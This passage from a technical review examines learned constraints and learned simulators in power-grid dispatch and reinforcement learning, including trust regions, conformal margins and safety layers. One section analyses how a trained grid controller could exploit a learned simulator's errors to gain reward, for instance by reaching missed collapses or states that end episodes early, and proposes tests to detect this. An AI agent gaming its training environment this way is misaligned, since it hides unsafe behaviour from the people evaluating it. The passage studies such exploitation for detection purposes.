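Zhang and colleagues then simulated the loss of the largest generator in each of the schedule's 24 periods. A conventional schedule without the learned constraints failed in all 24. The grid became unstable in 23 periods, and the frequency dropped by 1.66 Hz in the other. With the learned constraints, 19 periods met the limit and five (21%) violated it. Three of those five exceeded the permitted drop by 0.01 to 0.04 Hz, and the other two were unstable.

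In the 22 stable periods, the median prediction error was about 0.02 Hz, similar to the error on test data. The network never underestimated the frequency drop by more than 0.04 Hz. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a margin based on observed errors, and a margin of about 0.04 Hz would probably have removed the three small violations. In three other periods, the network overestimated the drop by 0.24 to 0.28 Hz. These errors were larger than any on test points with similar nadirs, so the optimizer had probably reached operating points unlike those in the test set. The errors happened to be on the safe side and only made the schedule more cautious than necessary.

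A frequency margin would not reliably prevent the two unstable periods. The frequency network predicted a drop of 0.98 Hz in both, but it was trained only on stable points, so unstable ones lay outside its data support. The stability network was supposed to exclude them, but it was only 78% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also penalized violations of the stability constraint instead of forbidding them, because strict enforcement made the search too slow. The two failures could therefore be unstable points that the stability network classified as stable, or violations that the penalty did not prevent.

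The study does not show how much active sampling contributed to the result, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare schedules made with the network trained on random samples. They also tried a 140-bus grid, where only 60 of 5,000 sampled points were stable. They attribute the low number to the test model, which combines many small generators into a few large ones. On this grid, stability was a more important limit than frequency, and their networks predicted stability less accurately.

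### The convex hull as a trust region

Better training data still leave the optimizer free to choose points far from any of them. A trust region removes that freedom. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, require the solution to lie in the convex hull of the training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A point $x$ is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points:

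$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i=1,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

These conditions are linear, so a solver can enforce them without working out the shape of the hull.

For example, suppose that all recorded dispatches of two generators lie close to three points: A at (20, 20) megawatts, B at (100, 20) and C at (20, 100). Reaching (80, 80) would require weights of −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 on A, B and C. The weight on A is negative, so the point is outside the hull and the optimizer cannot choose it. The point (60, 60) is halfway between B and C, so it is inside the hull, although the nearest records are about 57 megawatts away.

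Now suppose that the grid is insecure whenever both generators produce more than 50 megawatts. All the records are secure, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of dispatches it should reject. If demand is 120 megawatts and each generator's cost rises with the square of its output, the cheapest dispatch is (60, 60). The optimizer will choose this false-safe point, which lies inside the trust region.

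To handle such gaps, Maragno and colleagues divide the data into clusters and require the solution to lie in the convex hull of one cluster. In the example, this rules out (60, 60). But clustering does not prevent false-safe errors where data are plentiful, such as small errors along the security boundary. In the 14-bus study, the training points were spread across the generators' ranges, so their convex hull would have excluded few dispatches and probably prevented few of the 59 violations.

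The hull alone guarantees safety if the truly safe region is convex and the hull is built only from points known to be safe. The optimizer then does not need a learned constraint. Maragno and colleagues build their hull from all the training points, safe or not, so it does not have this guarantee.

### Food baskets inside and outside the hull

Maragno and colleagues tested the trust region on food aid for Syria. The optimizer chooses amounts of 25 foods to meet nutritional requirements at the lowest cost, and the resulting basket must also be palatable. A formula based on expert advice scores each basket's palatability from 0 to 1, and the minimum is 0.5. The optimizer uses a model trained on scored baskets instead of the formula, so the researchers could use the formula afterwards to check its choices.

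They trained six types of model on 121,589 baskets and solved the problem for 100 sets of costs. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted palatability.

| Model | Validation data | Optimized baskets, no trust region | Optimized baskets, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Support vector machine | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
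| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

A squared error of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, half of the scale. Without the trust region, five of the six models were therefore almost useless at the baskets the optimizer chose. The neural network's squared error rose 55-fold. With the trust region, its error returned to the validation level, but the decision tree's error was still about four times its validation level, and the boosted trees' error almost three times. So optimization can find errors inside the hull as well as outside it. Squared error is the same whether a prediction is too high or too low by a given amount, so these figures are not violation rates.

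This test also favoured a convex hull. The formula measures how far a basket is from the ideal amounts of five food groups, so the baskets that score at least 0.5 form a convex set, and a hull of the palatable training baskets alone would have contained only palatable baskets. The same may not hold for a power grid, because its secure region may not be convex.

A hull can also be too restrictive. In problems with many variables, most new points lie outside it, even where the model is still accurate. Maragno and colleagues therefore allowed solutions up to a distance $\varepsilon$ outside the hull. With a decision tree as the learned constraint, the average true palatability stayed near 0.5 for $\varepsilon$ below 0.25. Since 0.5 is also the limit, about half of the baskets could have violated it.

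When some decisions are yes or no, the hull excludes any combination of them that is not in the data. In another study, Maragno and colleagues used data from 495 groups of patients in clinical trials to design chemotherapy with limits on toxicity. Each drug has a variable that is 1 if the treatment includes it and 0 if not. A weighted average of treatments with different drug combinations would give fractions, so the solver can only combine treatments that used the same drugs, though it can choose new doses. The same would apply to a unit commitment problem, where each generator is on or off. The chemotherapy study cannot provide a true violation rate, because Maragno and colleagues could not observe the toxicity of the new treatments and estimated it with other learned models.

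### Requiring several models to agree

Maragno and colleagues also replace the single learned constraint with an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the data. If the models predict costs $\hat C_1,\dots,\hat C_P$, the optimizer must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbf 1\big[\hat C_i(x)\le d\big]\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so at most a share $\alpha$ of the models may reject the solution. With $\alpha=0$, all of them must accept it.

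Models trained on samples of the same data tend to share errors, especially where the data are sparse, so requiring several of them to agree excludes fewer unsafe points than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, five models that each wrongly accepted 10% of unsafe points would all accept only 0.001% of them. Even a single unsafe point can become the optimizer's solution if enough of the models accept it and it has a good objective value.

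For the food baskets, Maragno and colleagues trained 25 decision trees on random samples from 1,000 baskets. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0, violations became rarer and smaller. True palatability rose by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, almost twice as much as true palatability.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* tests ensembles of up to 50 models on the design of a reactor that makes benzene from methane, with a target of 90% truly feasible solutions. Ensembles of neural networks came close to the target, but those of decision trees, random forests or boosted trees did not. The ensembles were also slow, because the optimization problem has to include every model. With neural networks, they took about 100 times as long as the paper's own method, which uses two models and a calibrated margin.

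### Calibrating the margin

That method keeps the prediction $\hat h(x)$ inside the limit by at least $\hat q\,\hat u(x)$, where $\hat u(x)$ is the second model's estimate of the error. To find $\hat q$, engineers set aside $N$ labelled points for calibration and train neither model on them. For each of these points, they compute the score

$$s_i=\frac{|\hat h(x_i)-y_i|}{\hat u(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the measured value. A score of 2 means that the error was twice as large as predicted. They sort the scores and choose $\hat q$ as the one in position $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up. With 200 calibration points and a target of 90%, so that $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 181st smallest score.

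The reactor's output must be at least 50, so the optimizer has to satisfy

$$\hat h(x)-\hat q\,\hat u(x)\ge 50 .$$

Suppose $\hat q=1.5$ and the predicted output is 54. If the expected error is 2, the lower end of the interval is 51 and the optimizer may use the point. If the expected error is 3, the lower end is 49.5 and the optimizer must reject it.

For classifiers, the method needs no second model. It uses the calibration data to set a threshold and requires the network's score for every undesired class to fall below it.

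Standard conformal prediction guarantees that, for a new point drawn in the same way as the calibration points, the interval $\hat h(x)\pm\hat q\,\hat u(x)$ contains the true value with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The paper's theorem makes a stronger claim. Let $F$ be the set of points that satisfy all the optimizer's constraints, including the margin, and let $Y$ be the set of permitted true values. Then

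$$\Pr\big(h(x)\in Y\mid x\in F\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $h(x)$ is the true value. The theorem requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires the independence assumption mentioned earlier: for safe and unsafe points alike, acceptance by the optimizer must not affect the chance that the interval contains the true value.

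### Does the guarantee survive optimization?

The independence assumption fails even before an optimizer selects anything. The optimizer accepts a point only if its whole interval lies within the limit. An unsafe point's true value lies outside the limit, so if the point is accepted, the probability that its interval contains the true value is zero. The proof takes this probability to be at least $1-\alpha$. These probabilities are consistent only if a random unsafe point has no chance of being accepted, in which case no guarantee is needed.

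Assuming independence only for safe points does not fix the theorem, because the proof then shows only that the safe share of accepted points is at least 90% of itself, which is trivially true.

A weaker guarantee still holds if engineers calibrate separately for safe and unsafe points, as the proof assumes. The optimizer's constraints then accept a randomly drawn unsafe point with probability at most $\alpha$. This does not limit the share of accepted points that are unsafe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 random points are unsafe. With $\alpha=0.1$, up to 90 of them may pass. If all 90 pass, along with 60 of the 100 safe points, then 90 of the 150 accepted points, or 60%, are unsafe. The actual share would normally be much lower, because many unsafe points are far from the limit and easy to reject. But an optimizer can raise it again by choosing the accepted points with the best objective values.

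The paper acknowledges that the assumption could fail if the accepted region contains disproportionately many points where the intervals are unreliable, and calls this an unavoidable compromise. To support the assumption, it reports a test on 1,000 new points for the reactor, in which the neural network's intervals contained the true value for 95.4% of safe points and 89.3% of unsafe ones. These points were random, so the test does not show how reliable the intervals are at the points an optimizer chooses.

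### Feasibility and cost in the experiments

The method nevertheless worked well in the paper's experiments. Each approach solved 100 versions of the reactor problem with random costs. At least 90% of the conformal method's solutions were truly feasible with each of the four types of model. An ordinary learned constraint without a margin missed this 90% target with all four. With neural networks, the standard methods' solutions had costs about 7% lower on average than the conformal method's.

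The paper also tests a classifier of food baskets. Again, only the conformal method reached 90%, and costs differed by about 1%. The "true" palatability in this test came from a larger neural network trained on all the data, so the result measures agreement with another learned model, whose errors may resemble the classifier's.

With 100 problems, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The margin may be larger because the problems all used the same model and calibration data and, as in the 14-bus study, may not be independent tests.

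Thind and colleagues had a much worse result with a similar reactor, where adding a margin hardly reduced the violations. One likely reason is that their margin was the same everywhere. A margin that widens where the model is unreliable makes the optimizer less likely to choose points there. The error estimate $\hat u(x)$ is itself learned, though, so an optimizer can also favour points where it is too small.

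A safer approach would be to calibrate on the optimizer's own solutions and test the margin on new costs, as in the test proposed above for the 14-bus classifier. Engineers would have to solve the problems again for each margin they try, because changing the margin changes the solutions. The result would apply only to future problems whose costs come from the same distribution.

### Policies that change their own data

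Zhang and colleagues' sampling method needs access to the true constraint, because a simulator has to label every point it selects. Researchers could use it during reinforcement learning if they kept drawing new candidates from the states that the current policy visits. A fixed set drawn before training might contain no states like those the policy reaches later. At 2.5 seconds per simulation, 100 new labels would take about four minutes. If the candidates also included actions that the policy avoids, the method could correct false alarms as well as false-safe errors, because the classifier selects points on both sides of the limit.

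A convex hull requires only the training inputs, so it can be used where nobody can compute the true constraint. It is harder to apply to a policy than to a single decision. A dispatch optimizer chooses all the variables that the hull restricts, but a policy chooses only its action, and the state depends on earlier actions and outside events. Once the state is outside the range of the data, there may be no action that brings the state-action pair back into the hull. Conservative critics apply the same idea less strictly, penalizing unfamiliar actions instead of forbidding them.

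The hull also should not grow automatically as the policy explores, because adding every visited state and action without measuring the true cost there expands the trust region into areas where nobody has checked the model. Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions can signal an unfamiliar state without access to the true constraint, but agreement is not evidence of safety if none of the models was trained on similar data.

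The conformal method needs labelled outcomes for calibration, but it does not require querying the true constraint at chosen points. A change of policy undermines the calibration because the new policy's states and actions come from a different distribution than the calibration points. Researchers could collect new labelled data and recalculate $\hat q$ after each policy update. The new margin would suit the policy that produced the data, but the next update would move the policy towards actions that earn more reward under that margin, including those where the model still underestimates the cost.

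## Training a grid controller inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator replaces the whole grid, whereas the learned models in the dispatch studies replaced one part of an optimization problem. The simulator predicts the next state and the reward after each action, and the agent trains on these predictions. An error in these predictions can therefore affect the reward, the constraints and the state in which the agent acts next. Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) trained agents in several learned copies of a small distribution grid and tested them in the original simulator (*Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*).

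### The original simulator

Henry and Ernst (2021) created the original six-bus grid, ANM6-Easy, in *Gym-ANM*. It has homes with solar panels, a factory with a wind farm, and an electric-car charging garage with a battery. A connection to the wider network supplies any missing power and absorbs any surplus. Demand and the available wind and solar power follow the same pattern every day, in 15-minute steps.

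At each step, the agent sets the active and reactive power of the solar panels, the wind farm and the battery. Henry and Ernst built three problems into the day. At night, the wind farm can produce more than the lines can carry. In the morning and evening, the cars need more power than their line can deliver, so the battery must already hold enough charge to cover the rest. In the early afternoon, wind and solar output both exceed local demand.

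The reward at each step is

$$r_t=-\big(\Delta E_t+\lambda\,\Phi_t\big).$$

Here $\Delta E_t$ is the energy lost in the lines and the battery, plus any wind and solar energy the agent chose not to use. The penalty $\Phi_t$ is the total amount by which voltages and line flows are beyond their limits, multiplied by the step length in hours. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

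Henry and Ernst set $\lambda$ to 1,000, but Cestero and colleagues used 100. With this lower weight, the penalty for a voltage 0.01 p.u. beyond its limit at one bus is only $100\times0.25\times0.01=0.25$ per step. Occasional small violations may therefore be hard to detect from the total score.

### The learned copies

Cestero and colleagues collected two datasets of 100,000 transitions from the original simulator. A transition is a state, an action and the next state. They spread the starting points of one dataset evenly over all possible states and recorded the other from an agent that chose its actions at random. A state and an action together contain 24 numbers. If all of them could vary freely, testing two values of each would take almost 17 million points, so even the evenly spread samples were sparse.

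They trained five types of model on each dataset: linear regression, a decision tree, a random forest, a deep neural network and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

The sixth model was a physics-informed neural network, which learns from equations instead of recorded transitions. It consists of three networks. If the agent requests a setting that a device cannot physically reach, the original simulator substitutes the nearest possible one. One network learns this substitution for the solar panels and the wind farm, and another learns it for the battery. The third network predicts the voltages from the power $p_i$ entering at each bus. For active power, its training minimizes

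$$\mathcal L_P=\frac15\sum_{i=2}^{6}\Big(p_i-v_i\sum_k v_k\,(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik}+B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik})\Big)^2,$$

where $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ describe the electrical connections between the buses. The sum over $k$, multiplied by $v_i$, is the power that the predicted voltages imply. If the voltages are correct, it equals $p_i$ and the loss is zero. A similar term covers reactive power. Training therefore needs only sampled inputs, with no solutions from the simulator.

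Ordinary formulas then calculate the line flows and the reward from the predicted voltages. The physics-informed model also uses the exact clock, daily demand pattern and battery charging equation. The other models apparently had to predict the complete next state and the reward. The comparison therefore combines the effect of learning from physical equations with the effect of having less of the simulator to learn.

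### High accuracy, poor policies

The boosted trees predicted single transitions most accurately, with the physics-informed model close behind. Cestero and colleagues then trained an agent in each learned simulator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They ran 100 copies of the learned simulator in parallel and updated the policy after every 30 steps. After each update, they tested the policy in the original simulator for one episode of 3,000 steps, or about a month of grid operation.

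Only the agent trained in the physics-informed model clearly outperformed a random agent. In the original simulator, it scored about as well as an agent trained there. The boosted trees were almost perfectly accurate but did not produce a working policy.

Matching an agent trained in the original simulator is a weak standard. In Henry and Ernst's experiments, PPO averaged −93.6, well below the −14.7 scored by a conventional planner with perfect forecasts. These scores are only a rough guide to Cestero and colleagues' experiments, which used a different penalty weight.

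The successful agent usually kept the battery between 20% and 80% full and used it when the cars needed more power than their line could carry. It also left most of the available wind and solar power unused, although this increased the energy losses. Cestero and colleagues suggest that it was balancing these losses against voltage penalties. The learned simulator may instead have overestimated the voltage penalties and made the agent too cautious. Comparing the predicted and true voltages at the steps where the agent cut renewable output would help to show whether this happened.

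The physics-informed model took a median of 0.0021 seconds per step, compared with 0.0194 seconds for the original simulator. Although it was about nine times as fast, it only cut training time by about half. Testing in the original simulator may explain part of the difference. At these speeds, a test episode there takes about 58 seconds, while generating 3,000 training steps in the learned simulator takes about six seconds, even without running copies in parallel.

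The tests also required the original simulator to calculate the true voltages and line flows throughout training. Cestero and colleagues could therefore have counted violations with almost no extra work, but they report only the scores and energy losses.

### When the power flow equations have no solution

A learned simulator returns a next state for every input, even if the real grid would collapse. To see how this can happen, suppose that a single line supplies a load $P$ from a bus held at 1 p.u. The line has a reactance of 0.5 p.u. and no resistance, and the load uses no reactive power. The voltage $v$ at the load then satisfies

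$$v^2=\frac{1+\sqrt{1-P^2}}{2}.$$

The voltage is 0.95 p.u. at a load of 0.6, 0.89 at a load of 0.8, and 0.71 at a load of 1. Above 1, the square root has no real value because the line cannot deliver that much power. A regression model trained on loads up to 1 would still predict a voltage for a load of 1.05, perhaps around 0.7. Here the voltage is far too low well before the collapse, so the ordinary penalty would discourage the agent from going further. But grids with strong reactive power support can collapse at voltages much closer to normal.

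Cestero and colleagues therefore added a separate classifier to detect when the grid had collapsed. They took every transition that ended in a collapse from a set of realistic trajectories and added randomly chosen transitions that did not, giving a balanced set of 137,131. The classifier uses only two boosted trees, each at most five splits deep, and is about 99% accurate.

They do not report how many of the errors were missed collapses (false-safe errors) and how many were false alarms. If half of the test transitions were collapses, 99% accuracy could mean missing anywhere from 0% to 2% of them. The dispatch classifier on the 14-bus grid had the same accuracy, but 47% of the optimized dispatches it accepted were insecure.

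False alarms could also disrupt training, because the classifier checks thousands of steps in an episode and could raise one at any of them. If 1% of safe steps caused a false alarm at random, half of all episodes would end within 69 steps, or about 17 hours of grid time. Real errors probably cluster in particular states, so a policy could learn to avoid or seek out those states.

### What an agent could gain from the classifier's errors

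In Henry and Ernst's simulator, a collapse ends the episode and costs

$$\frac{r_{\text{clip}}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{100}{1-0.995}=20{,}000 .$$

The penalty for a collapse equals the discounted total from receiving the worst ordinary reward, −100, at every step forever. If the classifier misses a collapse, the learned simulator continues, and the penalty for that step is at most 100. It may be almost zero if the predicted voltages are within their limits. The agent can then keep taking the same action.

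The agent would learn to exploit a collapse that the learned simulator fails to predict only if the actions that cause it also earn more reward than safe ones, for example by using more wind power, and if the agent finds those actions during training. Tests in the original simulator would probably reveal this behavior, because the penalty for one collapse there would far outweigh the other rewards.

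Cestero and colleagues do not say whether their learned simulators also penalize a collapse by 20,000. If they do not, an agent could instead learn to reach states that the classifier wrongly labels as collapsed, because most rewards are negative and ending an episode early avoids further losses. The agent could then perform badly in the original simulator, where the episode would continue.

All the learned simulators apparently used the same classifier, so its errors alone cannot explain why only one of them produced a working policy. But less accurate state predictions may have led agents more often to states that the classifier misclassified.

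The physics-informed model offers another way to detect a collapse. The loss $\mathcal L_P$ and its counterpart for reactive power measure how far the predicted voltages are from solving the power flow equations. If no solution exists, no prediction can make both losses zero. A simulator could therefore end an episode whenever this mismatch exceeds a threshold, which would also catch large prediction errors. This test could still miss points just beyond the collapse. In the single-line example, the voltages for a load of 1 leave a mismatch of only 0.01 at a load of 1.01, where no solution exists.

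### Accumulated error, missing data or exploitation

Cestero and colleagues attribute the failure of the boosted trees to accumulated error. A learned simulator uses its own prediction as the input for the next step, so it carries earlier errors forward. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the error after $t$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

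With $L=0.9$, this never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. After 100 steps, it reaches $100\varepsilon$ with $L=1$ and about $138{,}000\varepsilon$ with $L=1.1$.

In ANM6-Easy, the main quantities that carry over from one step to the next are the time of day and the battery's charge. The clock determines demand and the available wind and solar power, and the agent's action determines most of the rest. If the boosted trees predicted the time slightly wrong at every step, the demand pattern could gradually shift. The physics-informed model could not make this error because its clock was exact. A simple test would be to give the boosted trees the same exact clock, demand pattern and battery equation. If they then produced a good policy, accumulated error probably caused their earlier failure.

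Three of the researchers had warned in an earlier study that repeated predictions might turn a learned simulator's output into noise. In that study, *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025) tested models on data from several sampling methods. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

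For a simulated four-legged robot, models trained on evenly spread samples had an average $R^2$ below −1. The best training data came from a mixture of a random agent, an expert agent and an agent trained to explore, and raised the average to 0.57. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, evenly spread samples gave 0.98, while data from the expert alone gave 0.40. For the grid, the researchers collected data only from a random agent, so the data-driven models might have done better with a mixture of agents.

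*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar, 2026) appears to report the same experiment. The grid, models, dataset sizes and median times all match, the times to four decimal places. The paper contains no new results, so it is not an independent replication.

Both papers report each model's error during episodes controlled by a random agent and by an expert agent. The physics-informed model had the lowest error. According to Alsheikhi and colleagues, the models received the true state before every prediction, so their errors could not accumulate. Exploitation is also an unlikely cause of the data-driven models' larger errors, because neither agent seems to have trained in the learned simulators. Those errors probably came from states that were rare or missing in the training data.

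Poor coverage of this kind could have affected the PPO agents even before their policies began to improve. Cestero and colleagues started each training episode in a state drawn at random from the whole state space, and the random agent's trajectories used to train the model may have included few similar states.

No direct evidence shows whether the controller exploited errors in the learned simulator. The exploitability theorem implies that an imperfect learned simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but this also applies to the physics-informed model, in which training succeeded.

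### How to tell the explanations apart

Cestero and colleagues plot each agent's score in the original simulator but not in the learned one. If the predicted score rose while the true score stayed low, the agent was learning something that worked only in the learned simulator. If both stayed low, PPO had failed to find a good policy even in the learned simulator, and the agent's exploiting that simulator's errors would be unlikely to explain the low true score.

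A gap between the two scores could still have several causes. To tell them apart, researchers could run each policy in the original simulator and use the learned simulator to predict each next step from the true state. They could repeat this for policies trained elsewhere. The table shows the results expected for each cause.

| Explanation | Errors when the model starts each step from the true state | Predicted score minus true score |
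|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | Small for all policies | Positive or negative; grows with the length of the run |
| Missing data | Large in unfamiliar states, wherever the policy was trained | Positive or negative |
| Exploitation | Too optimistic, mainly for policies trained in that model | Positive; grows as training proceeds |

A policy can also exploit the simulator by learning action sequences along which small model errors add up in its favour. Researchers could detect this by training a second model of the same type on a different sample of the data. If the policy scores well in the model it trained in but badly in the second, it probably depends on errors specific to the first. The test would miss errors that both models share.

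For constraints, the key measurement is the share of steps that the learned simulator predicts to be within all limits but that violate at least one limit in the original simulator. If the policy exploits the learned simulator's errors, this share would rise during training, and by more than it would for an equally good policy trained in the original simulator. The comparison is needed because a better policy may operate closer to the limits, where prediction errors more often lead to missed violations.

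A limited search found no grid study that tracks true violations while an agent trains against a learned model, although one may exist. In a related experiment, *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a neural network to imitate grid dynamics, using data from a load-shedding policy with random noise added to its actions. It then trains one agent in this learned model and another in GridPACK, a conventional grid simulator, and compares their average rewards during training. Average reward alone does not show how often an agent breaks the voltage limits.

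### Planning with learned dynamics and costs

Outside power grids, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did count true violations during training in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*. Their simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or touching fragile objects. Four or five neural networks predict the robot's next state, and a boosted-tree classifier predicts whether that state violates a constraint.

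The robot chooses actions with a planner instead of a trained policy. At every step, the planner draws 500 sequences of eight actions and discards any that at least one of the networks predicts will lead to a state the classifier labels unsafe. It keeps the 12 remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. It then draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After up to eight rounds, the robot takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

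Liu and colleagues compared this with two planners that subtract a large penalty for predicted violations instead of discarding unsafe sequences. All three used the same types of learned model with the same settings. The table gives the average number of true violations in the first 10,000 training steps.

| Task | Discard unsafe sequences | Penalty, repeated sampling | Penalty, one round of random sampling |
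|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder course | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, easier course | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder course | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The optimization method therefore strongly affected the number of violations under similar learned constraints. But the counts include both violations that the models failed to predict and violations that a planner predicted but accepted for a higher reward. Only the unpredicted ones are false-safe errors, and Liu and colleagues do not report them separately.

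Liu and colleagues' models also keep learning, unlike the learned grid simulators. The robot adds each new state and its true cost to the training data, and regular retraining can correct false-safe errors. Liu and colleagues also limit the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that the classifier is not biased towards labelling states safe. Requiring all the networks to predict a safe path helps with uncertain dynamics, but it does not protect against errors in the constraint, because a single classifier judges every predicted state.

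## Learned safety layers in voltage control

A penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't prevent them. A safety layer predicts whether an action will break a limit and, if so, replaces it with the nearest action it predicts to be safe. If the prediction is wrong, the replacement may also break the limit. Some researchers fit the prediction model to data, while others derive it from the physics of the power network.

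### A linear model of each action's effect

The best-known learned safety layer comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They consider measurable quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, each of which must stay within a limit $C$. For each such quantity $c$, a small neural network predicts how much each part of the action $a$ will change it in one step:

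$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a .$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next state. The network takes the state as input and returns the sensitivities $g(s)$. The sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but the predicted effect is always linear in the action.

If the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the layer looks for the closest action that keeps every predicted quantity within its limit. When at most one constraint binds, the answer is a short formula:

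$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top\mu+c-C}{g^\top g}\right),\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g .$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action is predicted to exceed the limit. If no excess is predicted, $\lambda$ is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shifts the action just far enough for the prediction to equal the limit. $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of a small optimization problem that the layer solves at every step.

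Dalal and colleagues fitted the sensitivities for each task to 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then trained agents to steer a simulated ball or spaceship without touching the boundaries. In ten runs of each of the four tasks, agents with the safety layer never broke a true constraint, while agents trained with only a penalty near the boundaries did so in a substantial share of episodes.

The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 on each axis, but the layer enforced limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to leave a margin for its errors. Small violations of these inner limits did not count.

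Dalal and colleagues also found that a more accurate model could make a worse safety layer. Networks trained on episodes that each repeated one random action predicted validation data more accurately than networks trained on episodes with a new random action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. The researchers concluded that varied exploration in the data mattered more than a low validation error.

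### A wrong sensitivity at one bus

Suppose that one inverter controls the voltage at one bus. The voltage is 1.04 p.u., the upper limit is 1.05, and the policy proposes to raise the inverter's reactive power by 1 megavar (MVAr). Each extra megavar really raises the voltage by 0.03 p.u., but the learned sensitivity is only 0.02. The layer therefore predicts 1.06 and calculates

$$\lambda=\frac{0.02\times1+1.04-1.05}{0.02^2}=25,\qquad a^*=1-25\times0.02=0.5 .$$

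The layer predicts that the corrected action of 0.5 MVAr will bring the voltage exactly to the limit of 1.05. The true voltage is $1.04+0.03\times0.5=1.055$, which exceeds the limit. With the correct sensitivity of 0.03, the layer would have allowed only 0.33 MVAr.

At the next step, the layer measures 1.055 and lowers the reactive power by 0.25 MVAr, which brings the voltage to 1.0475. If the policy keeps outputting more reactive power than the layer allows, the voltage then rises to 1.05125 and falls again. Each deviation from the limit is half the size of the last, but the voltage still exceeds the limit at every second step. If the true sensitivity were more than twice the learned one, the swings would grow until the inverter reached its capacity.

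Overestimating the sensitivity does not solve the problem. With a learned value of 0.04, the layer would allow only 0.25 MVAr at the first step, which is safe. But if the sun came out and pushed the voltage to 1.06, the layer would lower the reactive power by only 0.25 MVAr, leaving the voltage at 1.0525, still above the limit.

### SAVER and its physical voltage model

On a grid, several buses can reach their voltage limits at once, so the formula for a single binding constraint is often not enough. *SAVER* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard solver to find the nearest safe action for all buses together. Its controller adjusts the reactive power of inverters every six seconds.

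Only the policy in SAVER comes from learning. The safety layer uses a simplified form of the power flow equations,

$$\mathbf v=\mathbf v_0+\mathbf R\mathbf p+\mathbf X\mathbf q ,$$

where $\mathbf v_0$ is the voltage at the start of the feeder, and $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are the active and reactive power entering at each bus. The matrices $\mathbf R$ and $\mathbf X$ describe how strongly that power affects each voltage. They follow from the layout of the network and the resistance and reactance of its lines.

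The paper's guarantee that voltages stay within safe bounds depends on the simplified equation, correct matrices and inverters with enough capacity to reach a safe setting. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could estimate the matrices from past measurements. That would make the layer a learned constraint, subject to the same kind of error as in the one-bus example. They leave the margin needed for such errors to future work.

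Chen and colleagues tested the controller on a 13-bus feeder with 14,420 samples and recalculated the voltages with the full power flow equations. The violation rate was 10.82% for the policy alone and 0.01% with the safety layer. The layer raised average reactive power from 1.543 to 1.829 kVAr. They attribute the remaining violations to the simplified equation or to cases that the inverters could not correct.

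The simplified equation leaves out line losses, so its predicted voltages are slightly too high. This error makes the prediction cautious at the upper limit, and the policy's violations on the plotted day were above that limit, around noon. At the lower limit, the error could make an unsafe voltage look safe, so an evening of heavy demand would be a harder test. The paper reports no test with wrong line parameters, so its 0.01% result does not show how well an estimated model would work.

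### A margin for wrong line parameters

Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, built a safety layer for a grid whose line parameters are uncertain. They assume the operator knows the network's layout but has inaccurate resistances and reactances. The true values differ from the nominal ones by a normally distributed error, $\mathcal N(0,0.3)$. If 0.3 is a relative standard deviation, errors of 30% are common.

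Before training, they compare the inaccurate model with the accurate one under random actions and record 50 samples of the error. From these samples, they calculate lower and upper bounds that should contain the error with at least 90% probability under every error distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the sampled one. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

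The bounds become margins. If $v_i$ is the predicted squared voltage at bus $i$, the layer requires

$$\underline V^2\le v_i+\underline{\Delta v}_i,\qquad v_i+\overline{\Delta v}_i\le\overline V^2 ,$$

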